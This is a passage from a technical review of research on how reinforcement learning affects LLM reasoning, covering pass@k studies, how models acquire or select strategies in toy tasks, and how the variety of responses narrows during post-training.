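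Both arguments treat each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a hard problem requires three unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. The model will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 16 rollouts will almost certainly all fail. But some easier problems might need only one of those steps, and training on them can reward each step. If this raises the rate of each step to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem one time in eight, even though it never earned a reward on that problem. The sampling argument shows that a model can't learn from a problem it never solves, but the model may still learn to solve that problem by training on others.

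Wu and colleagues' proof also implies that exact reweighting cannot lower pass@k for any k. If pass@k falls during training, the cause must be a difference between real training and exact reweighting, such as small groups of rollouts or updates on one question that affect another.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning often lowers pass@k when k is large. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reinforced models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The reinforced models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its reinforced version at 128 attempts.

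Yue and colleagues also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
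| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

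Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths that the reinforced model uses. Their counts of solved problems don't establish this, because the reinforced model could use a new method on a problem the base model could already solve. As more direct evidence, they measured the base model's perplexity on the reinforced model's responses to two AIME problems and found it fairly low. But perplexity averages over every token, so it would barely reflect a single improbable choice, even if the strategy depended on it. If a response has 999 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is about 1.13, compared with 1.11 without the improbable token.

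These runs were also fairly short. Nvidia's ProRL (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. It argues that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before, even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate Nvidia paper on prolonged training, reports average improvements of 15.7% in mathematics and 25.9% on GPQA-Diamond. Both papers started from the same model, which had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

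Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two ProRL models on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question.

| Model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Some questions will have switched between solved and unsolved by chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one test and fail in the next. Chance alone should produce roughly equal gains and losses, but the second version lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

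The gains were mostly outside mathematics. The first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle: transforming a row of digits, moving boxes, and coloring a graph with 20 points. Format may account for part of that lead. The digit puzzles require spaces between digits, and the box puzzles require a list in a particular computer-readable layout. Wu and colleagues corrected common formatting faults before grading, but any fault they missed would count as a failed attempt. Still, the results on these puzzles, along with Ring-Zero's early rise in pass@1024, are the best evidence from ordinary benchmarks that reinforcement can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

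ProRL's progress eventually stalled. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training its 3,000-step model with either 16 or 512 rollouts per question. With 16, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours and 63.0 in 174. A strategy that the model uses in 1% of rollouts is missing from most groups of 16 but appears in over 99% of groups of 512, so training has many more chances to reward it. However, the gains were small, and the score measures how reliably the model solves problems in a single attempt, not how many it can solve given repeated attempts.

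Later work mostly supports Yue and colleagues' findings about ordinary reinforcement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly before reinforcement and correctly after it. The starting model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to formatting and reports a modest further gain in reasoning from longer training.

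Studies that count newly solved problems also have to account for selection bias. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one system solved eight problems that two others had failed in 16 attempts each. Its success rate on those eight was 9.4%, but fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts, because the researchers had selected problems it happened to solve.

Training on a teacher's solutions can help a model solve more problems. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's prompt asked for self-reflection and several approaches, so these few examples also introduced a seed format. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained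 on DeepSeek-R1's responses solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

### Choosing between two taught strategies

All these studies start from models whose pretraining data outsiders can't fully inspect. To get around this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model specific strategies before reinforcement in *Select and Improve*. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, so 10 + 10 is 9. They also replaced the numbers in each problem with scrambled codes to make the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful.

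In one of their problems, the model starts with 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4. Without the codes, the two strategies are:

| Forward | Backward |
|---|---|
| 7 + 3 = 10 | Call the result x. |
| 10 + 10 = 20, which wraps to 9 | Undo "multiply by 4". Since 4 × 3 = 12, which wraps to 1, this means multiplying by 3, which gives 3x. |
| 9 × 4 = 36, which wraps to 3 | Undo the additions: 3x − 10 − 3 = 3x − 13. |
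| The result is 3. | This must equal the starting number, 7. So 3x = 20, which wraps to 9, and x = 3. |

Forward reasoning is easier here because the model only has to track one number, while backward reasoning requires an equation. But backward reasoning is easier when a problem gives the result and asks for the starting number.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations, using only forward solutions for one copy, only backward solutions for another, and a random mixture for the third. All three then solved about 80% of new problems of that length. The single-strategy models solved nearly all the problems that suited their strategy and between 55% and 65% of the others. The mixed model could use either strategy but applied one at random.

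Next came GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only the answer. The table shows accuracy on problems of this harder kind.

| Model | Finding the result, before | Finding the result, after | Finding the start, before | Finding the start, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% | 24.5% | 50.8% |
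| Mixed | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model learned which strategy suited which problem within about 40 steps, then kept getting better at carrying out both. The results were similar in all three runs. By contrast, the models in *Echo Chamber* usually settled on one format for all problems.

When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the training problems so that 75% or 90% asked for the result, forward reasoning rose to the same share of responses, and accuracy stayed nearly perfect. A strategy can therefore become much more common simply because many training problems suit it.

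The models needed harder problems to get better at a strategy. After reinforcement on problems with only two to five operations, the backward model's accuracy on longer problems fell from 24.5% to 18.4%. The mixed model improved to 60.0%, mainly by getting better at choosing which strategy to use.

Neither single-strategy model discovered the strategy it lacked. On the problems that didn't suit them, both models were right about 11% of the time, close to the 9% expected from guessing randomly among 11 numbers. GRPO therefore had some correct rollouts to reward, but most were probably lucky guesses, and rewarding those would not have led the model to a better method. Twenty passes through examples of one strategy had probably also made the other extremely rare.

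A further experiment chained several problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. When fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately.

### Learning to take shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a word game. Its grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings. In one version, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. The model receives the word ndiq and has to contract it to a single letter:

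1. nd becomes q, which gives qiq.
2. iq becomes s, which gives qs.
3. qs becomes a.

The game allows two kinds of valid shortcut. A *parallel contraction* carries out separate steps together, such as turning ndiq directly into qs. A *macro contraction* combines successive steps, such as turning nds directly into a. Abdulsalam and colleagues call any other departure from the single-step rules *spurious*. Since they know the whole grammar, a program can classify every line the model writes.

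They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, so it had never seen a shortcut. Then they trained it with GRPO and a limit of 256 tokens per response. Each line of a solution contains the whole word before and after the change, so long solutions exceed the limit. At level 1, the shortest solution that uses only single expansions and contractions just fits. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on. They used levels 1 to 3 for the GRPO training and tested the model on problems up to level 5.

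With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024 before reinforcement | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Each level had only 16 problems, but the model failed all of its almost 33,000 attempts across the two levels. Its average success rate on those problems was therefore very probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, even though its training had included neither level.

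At first the model mainly improved at single steps, and shortcuts came later. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions rose later still. By the end, most macro contractions repeated ones the model had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of shortcuts rather than finding each one by luck.

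The reward kept the format fixed while the strategy changed. A response earned a reward only if every line had the required three fields, each line started from the word that ended the previous one, and the last letter was right. The format probably also encouraged the change in strategy, because writing out the whole word twice per line used up the token limit.

The reward did not check whether each step followed the grammar. If it had accepted only single-step rules, a response with a macro contraction would have received no reward, and training would have discouraged the strategy that solved the hardest problems. How much the format check covers can therefore affect whether a seed format limits discovery.

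### Learning from failed attempts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, a form of self-training that, like *STaR*, learns only from correct responses. Both methods used the same problems, rewards and number of rollouts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning did not lack experimentation. It produced many departures from the single-step rules, but most were spurious. A response can contain an invalid step and still end with the right letter, and fine-tuning then copies the whole response, including the mistake. GRPO also uses the failures. For any feature of a response, the direction of its push depends on

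k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, n is the number that succeed, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of successful and failed rollouts with that feature. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The expression equals 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, one of which contains the step, so the model learns to repeat it.

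The researchers show that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods would move the model in the same direction. In practice they differ because developers train models repeatedly on small samples.

### What pretraining had to provide

Whether the model developed shortcuts depended on its pretraining, in which a weight called ρ controlled how strongly the random chains favored contractions over expansions. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction was 1/4 with ρ = 1 and 4/7 with ρ = 4. Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed shortcuts, and a higher ρ made shortcuts appear earlier and more often.

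Raising ρ makes contractions more common and also makes more of them occur in a row. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a dataset with as many contractions as the ρ = 2 version but fewer in a row. The resulting model behaved much like the one with ρ = 1. Frequent contractions were not enough, and the data apparently also had to contain them in sequence before reinforcement could compress them.

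Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar with chained problems. In both experiments, the model needed some examples of steps in sequence, from pretraining or fine-tuning, before reinforcement could build on them.

### The same test in a language model

In the word game, a shortcut is a fixed string of letters, which a model could memorize. To test for a more general skill, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, such as (B XOR B) XOR A. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false and the whole circuit equals A. The single-step method replaces B XOR B with "false" and then simplifies the rest, while a macro goes directly to A.

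The researchers used made-up symbols for the logical operations and taught the model their meanings in a cold start that demonstrated only single steps. They then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fit within that limit when written in single steps, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

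The macros also worked with new variable names. The training problems had required two types of macro, and the model applied both correctly on all 42 circuits where they were relevant. It applied a third, closely related type, which training had never required, on seven of nine circuits. It did not use a structurally different simplification, which replaces "(X and Y) or X" with X, on any of 11 circuits.

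Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably included these rules of logic, so the macros may be new only compared with the fine-tuned model. The made-up symbols make direct recall harder but don't rule it out. But the simplification the model never used is also a standard textbook rule, and one might have expected it to appear too if reinforcement had only uncovered textbook knowledge.

### Why the two experiments differ

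Part of the disagreement is over what to call a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better combination of known steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues call a reusable combination a new strategy. Both groups agree that the steps have to exist before reinforcement.

In the word game, the model can also earn a reward for each small discovery. One shortcut is enough to solve a level 2 problem, and the model can use it again at level 3. In the arithmetic task, a forward model that tries a single backward step probably gains nothing, because backward reasoning helps only when the model carries it through to the end.

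The token limit strengthened that effect. A solution with only single steps could not fit within the limit at level 2 or above, so correct answers there generally required a shortcut. In the arithmetic task, forward reasoning remained possible but was unreliable on half of the problems, and the occasional lucky guess still earned full reward.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained for only 500 to 1,000 steps. Training steps aren't directly comparable between experiments, but Abdulsalam and colleagues would have seen very few macro contractions if they had stopped after 1,000 iterations. More training might still not have helped the single-strategy arithmetic models, since they learned nothing about method from most of their successes on the unsuitable problems.

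Nobody appears to have varied these factors within one task. A simple first test would be to run the word game without its token limit. If shortcuts still became common, the limit would matter less than the sequence of small rewards.

### Whether learned strategies carry over

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily reinforcement teaches models to combine skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result with chained problems conflicts with an earlier result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model did learn to combine skills it already had. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests training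 on combined tasks from the start, because training on them also helped with the separate skills, while training on separate skills did not reliably help with combinations.

A strategy that becomes common in training can also disappear on harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short programs that transform strings of digits. The model saw a program and an output and had to find two inputs that would produce that output. It could work backwards through the program, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or try one string after another.

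After reinforcement, the model used derivation in 85% of its responses to problems like those in training, and about 90% of its answers were right. On three of four harder test sets, it used derivation in less than 50% of its responses and often listed possible strings until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy was 6% when the programs changed the string's length, which none of the training programs did.

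The instructions and output format never changed, so the model had tied the strategy to features of the problems. Pang and Wang then trained another version on data in which half the problems had exactly one valid input. These problems were less like the test problems, which all asked for several answers, but working backwards solved them more reliably. The new version did about as well as the earlier one on familiar problems and used derivation almost twice as often on the harder ones.

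## What happens to the variety of reasoning styles

Training usually leaves a model with fewer ways of answering a question than it had at the start. Both reinforcement and fine-tuning on worked examples can cause this loss, and its apparent size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The loss is weak evidence that a seed format has persisted, because the model may have narrowed to a different format.

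### Ways to measure variety

Most measures compare several responses to the same question. The simplest are based on wording, such as a count of distinct word sequences. *Semantic distance* uses a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 when they point in the same direction, and the average over all pairs gives one figure per question.

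Researchers can also sort the responses into groups, such as strategies, and calculate the effective number of groups:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of responses in group i. Two equally common strategies count as 2, a split of 75 to 25 counts as about 1.75, and a single strategy counts as 1. The *Vendi Score* applies the same idea to similarities between embeddings, so it doesn't need labels. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2. Pass@k is a less direct measure of variety, since it rises with variety only when the variety leads to more right answers.

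These measures can disagree. Suppose two models each answer the earlier problem about pens and notebooks correctly four times. Model P always sets up an equation but begins each response with a different sentence. Model Q always begins with the same sentence, but it sets up an equation in two responses and, in the other two, starts from ten pens and swaps some for notebooks.

| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
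|---|---|---|
| Effective number of opening sentences | 4 | 1 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1 | 2 |
| pass@4 | 100% | 100% |

Model P varies more in wording and model Q varies more in strategy, but both have the same pass@4. Either model could score higher on semantic distance, depending on how strongly the embedding reflects phrasing. *Rebellious Student* (2026) argues that embedding similarity, overlap in word sequences and counts of different answers pick up surface variation instead of meaningful differences in reasoning.

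### Variety at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed variety through every stage of training after the base model. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, because its developers publish the model from each stage. Three lines of development start from the same base model:

- The **Think** line begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows, then reinforcement with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty.
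- **Instruct** goes through the same three stages but answers directly. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed.
- **RL-Zero** is a zero start with six versions, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks. The table gives the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level. The last column gives the average share of the base level that the RL-Zero models kept.

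| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Think: reinforcement | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: reinforcement | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95 |
| MATH geometry | −46 | +3 | +4 | −9 | −42 | +2 | 92 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 105 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 94 |
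| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100 |
| PRISM (contested values) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93 |

The Think line lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, before reinforcement began. Instruct lost more at the DPO stage, and the two finished with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Reinforcement made little difference on average in either line, though it removed a large share of Instruct's variety on GSM8K.

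Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss of variety in the Think line to its narrow set of teachers. Instruct's fine-tuning supports this, because it started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. But the two sets of examples differ in more than the number of sources, because only one contains long reasoning. Nobody trained a Think model on traces from ten teachers to see whether it would stay more varied.

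RL-Zero's 93% may not be strong evidence that reinforcement on its own preserves variety, because a model that hardly changes will keep most of its variety anyway. The RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56%, whereas the Think model reached 93% accuracy. Either reinforcement had changed little about how the RL-Zero models answer such questions, or the test did not bring out what they had learned.

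For the Think line, the researchers deleted everything between the think tags and measured only the final answer, whereas they measured the base model's full text. Part of the drop may therefore come from comparing short write-ups with full working, although this can't explain the similar drop in Instruct, which has no think block. Because of the deletion, the figures also don't show how many strategies a Think model tries while reasoning.

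The measures gave conflicting results here too. On WritingPrompts, the score for distinct wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. On GSM8K, semantic distance fell by 70%, yet every model Karouzos and colleagues tested had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%.

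Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Among correct responses alone, less than a tenth of the drop on HumanEval remained, so most of the loss there occurred because wrong programs disappeared. The remaining share was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests instruction following.

### Switching off the reasoning

A think block might itself limit variety by starting every response with the same kind of text. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty think block, so the models had to answer immediately. The quality column shows accuracy for the two mathematics tasks and win rates for the others, based on a judge model's choices. The judge compared summaries with reference summaries, and stories with the base model's stories.

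| Task | Variety: base | Variety: Think | Variety: Think, empty block | Quality: Think | Quality: Think, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 | 51% | 20% |
| TL;DR (forum summaries) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
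| WritingPrompts | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |

On mathematics, removing the reasoning made the models less accurate without making their answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights, not the response format. They also write that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. The empty block restored about a fifth of the lost variety on XSum and more than four-fifths on TL;DR. Quality fell sharply at the same time, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

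The experiment tests only how the format affects the model when it answers. Training with a think block could still have narrowed the model's range of reasoning styles in a way that an empty block can't undo. To find out, researchers would have to train matching models with and without the block.

### The format of the question

*Format* can also mean the form in which a question is asked. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, found that this form had a large effect on the strategies a model learned. They changed the questions, not the instructions for reasoning, so the result does not concern a seed format, but the paper does offer another way to label strategies.

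Gandhi and colleagues had looked for four behaviors chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues let the categories come from the responses instead:

1. A language model read responses from three reasoning models and proposed contrasting pairs of strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up. This produced 4,057 pairs.
2. A second model turned each pair into an embedding.
3. A clustering program merged similar pairs, which left six dimensions, including the type of reasoning and the focus of verification.
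4. The language model wrote a guide for telling the two sides of each dimension apart.
5. It then used the guide to assign every response to one side or the other and to write a report on it.

Four people checked 100 responses and judged the results at each stage reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on the four fixed behaviors. Forcing a choice between two sides is a weakness because a response that works both top-down and bottom-up still gets only one label.

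For the training experiment, Lee and colleagues made a multiple-choice version of a set of free-form mathematics problems by having GPT-4o write four wrong options for each. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each version with GRPO. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. To test the effect of subject, they compared multiple-choice mathematics with multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. They rewarded only correct answers.

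Changing the subject matter produced small differences in the resulting strategies, with Cohen's d below 0.2, while changing from multiple-choice to free-form questions produced values of up to 1.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The model trained on multiple-choice questions gave short, structured responses and considered several approaches early on. The free-form model followed one approach, kept checking it, and wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the other model. Lee and colleagues counted these on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests without answer options, so the difference in style had carried over to another kind of question. The five-prompt study lacks this kind of evidence, although the difference here was caused by the training task.

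When a question comes with answer options, a model can earn a reward by guessing, testing the options or ruling them out instead of deriving the answer. The result therefore fits the view that training selects whatever strategies earn a reward.

A measure of variety can miss a reversal in reasoning style. On one mathematics benchmark, the multiple-choice model worked bottom-up in nearly 85% of its responses and the free-form model in about 15%. Both splits have an effective number of 1.53, so the two models are equally varied on this dimension even though they usually use opposite strategies.

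### A sharp drop in the first 20 steps

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, tracked variety during reinforcement learning. They trained two models that work with images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and measured the semantic distance between 10 responses to each question. Under GRPO, this distance fell sharply within the first 20 steps, when the models had seen only a small part of the training data. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models settled on a few strategies and spent the rest of training refining them.

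Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, because the models in the five-prompt study probably learned the required tags within about 20 steps too. If all responses adopt the same layout and similar opening phrases, their embeddings will move closer together even if the strategies stay the same. Steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable, and Tian and colleagues don't report how many strategies disappeared in those 20 steps. Their published examples do show differences in strategy between other models. On a geometry problem, a reinforced model kept solving equations and making errors, while its base model also tried the simpler method of checking candidates.

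Their remedy, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), samples 15 responses to a question, sorts them into three groups by embedding, and calculates GRPO's advantages within each group. For example, if four of five responses are correct in group A and one of five in group B, ordinary GRPO pools all ten and gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +3 in group A and −3 in group B, which pushes the model toward A. Calculated within each group, the advantages are +0.5 for correct responses and −2 for wrong ones in A, and +2 and −0.5 in B. They add up to zero in each group, so the model can improve at both approaches without A displacing B.

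MUPO also adds a reward for diversity:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + λ · R_diversity

R_diversity is a response's average distance from the responses in the other groups, and only correct responses receive it. Without that condition, a model could increase its reward by writing unusual nonsense. The weight λ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, so the model explores more at first and concentrates on accuracy later.

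The table compares 7-billion-parameter models on six mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. Vision-R1 is an existing model trained with GRPO.

| Model | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, four attempts | General, one attempt | General, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40.1% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Vision-R1 | 49.1% | 52.8% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| MUPO | 51.6% | 58.8% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

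Three extra attempts raised the base model's mathematics score by 16.4 points but Vision-R1's by only 3.7. MUPO regained part of the benefit of extra attempts while improving accuracy on the first. With four attempts, the base model still did better than MUPO on three of the nine benchmarks. A fairer comparison used the same data and varied only the number of groups. The average over five benchmarks was 51.9% with one group, which is equivalent to GRPO, and 55.4% with three.

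The embeddings limit what MUPO can preserve. MUPO always forms three groups, even when every response uses the same strategy, in which case it would reward differences in wording.

### Rewarding different answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, measure variety by counting different final answers instead of using embeddings. They compared all the answers a model sampled during training with an equal number from the starting model. The trained model produced fewer different answers, even to questions it had not yet solved. Those questions gave it no reward to learn from, so the loss must have spread from questions it had solved. They call this a transfer of diversity degradation.

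They then tested two kinds of bonus. The historical one favors answers that have been rare so far in training. If the model has given answer a to question x N(x, a) times, the bonus is

1/√N(x, a) − b₀

where b₀ is a constant. With b₀ at 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus on its first three appearances and a negative one from the fifth onwards. The second method, batch exploration, ignores the past and penalizes an answer for each time it repeats within the current group of rollouts.

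The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over four sets of competition problems and three runs. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the easier of two question sets, and Qwen2.5-7B on the harder one.

| Method | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Historical bonus | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Batch penalty | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

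The gains are modest, and some are within the variation between runs. An earlier version of the historical bonus, without b₀, helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably help on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the model back to wrong answers too often. On the harder question set, the final version raised Llama's best pass@1 from 21.8% to 24.3% but lowered its best pass@32 from 47.4% to 44.8%. Models trained with the batch penalty generally kept more variety at the end of training but solved fewer training questions than those trained with the historical bonus.

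Counting distinct answers works only when models give a manageable number of them per question. In these experiments, the base models averaged fewer than 50. The count is also a poor measure of variety in strategy, because it treats two correct solutions by different methods as the same and two arithmetic slips within one method as different.

### Narrowing onto which format?

Suppose a seed format asks for a numbered plan, and before reinforcement a model writes plans in 60% of its responses and ordinary prose in 40%. The effective number of formats is 1.96. It falls to 1.22 whether training ends with 95% plans or 95% prose, even though the seed format has persisted in the first case and almost disappeared in the second.

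Both outcomes occur in practice. In the five-prompt study, the model trained with the coding prompt mostly wrote code, whereas one of the small models in *Echo Chamber* narrowed onto a format that initially made up only 28% of its responses. When several formats work equally well, the bandit theorem suggests that chance can decide which one remains. To show persistence, researchers need to report the seed format's own share of responses before and after training, preferably under a neutral prompt.

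Stable variety can be just as misleading. A model could keep its required tags in every response while using five strategies inside them. Or it could have lost its variety before reinforcement began, as the Think line did. That line's variety dropped sharply during fine-tuning and changed little afterwards, as one would expect if the style of the worked examples persisted. But Karouzos and colleagues measured the spread of the answers, not their resemblance to the teachers', so the persistence of that style remains an inference.

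Protecting variety can even make the starting formats persist more. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses varied correct solutions from the base model during training, so the model loses substantially fewer of the correct reasoning behaviors it inherited. The model stays more varied because it keeps more of its starting formats.

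### When narrowing does harm

Narrowing is harmless when the lost responses were wrong, or differed from the remaining ones only in ways that don't affect the answer. Using one strategy per question can also be harmless if the model can still choose a different strategy for another question. The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on two arithmetic strategies learned to choose between them in this way. Measures that compare responses to the same question would show a loss of variety in such a model, even though it kept both strategies and became more accurate.

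Losing a strategy does harm when a later question needs it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this in Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 problems. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions that the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. At step 275, the model failed on 36% of the problems it had solved at step 50.

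Zhou and Li then asked whether the model had lost the ability to carry out the missing solutions or had merely stopped starting them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and split the chance of using a group into two factors:

P(solve through group b) = P(start in b) × P(finish correctly, having started in b)

The model completed a valid solution from groups it rarely entered 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% when the researchers supplied the first number and operation. Earlier in training, it had succeeded only 11.3% of the time from matching starts, so it had become better at finishing from a supplied start. The solutions were mostly still available, but the model had stopped producing their first steps on its own.

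Prompts that named a method did not restore the variety, but mixing the weights of the model's later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. This kind of recovery is unusually easy in Countdown because the first calculation largely determines the solution. Zhou and Li found that on longer mathematics problems, difficulty in finishing became a second obstacle.

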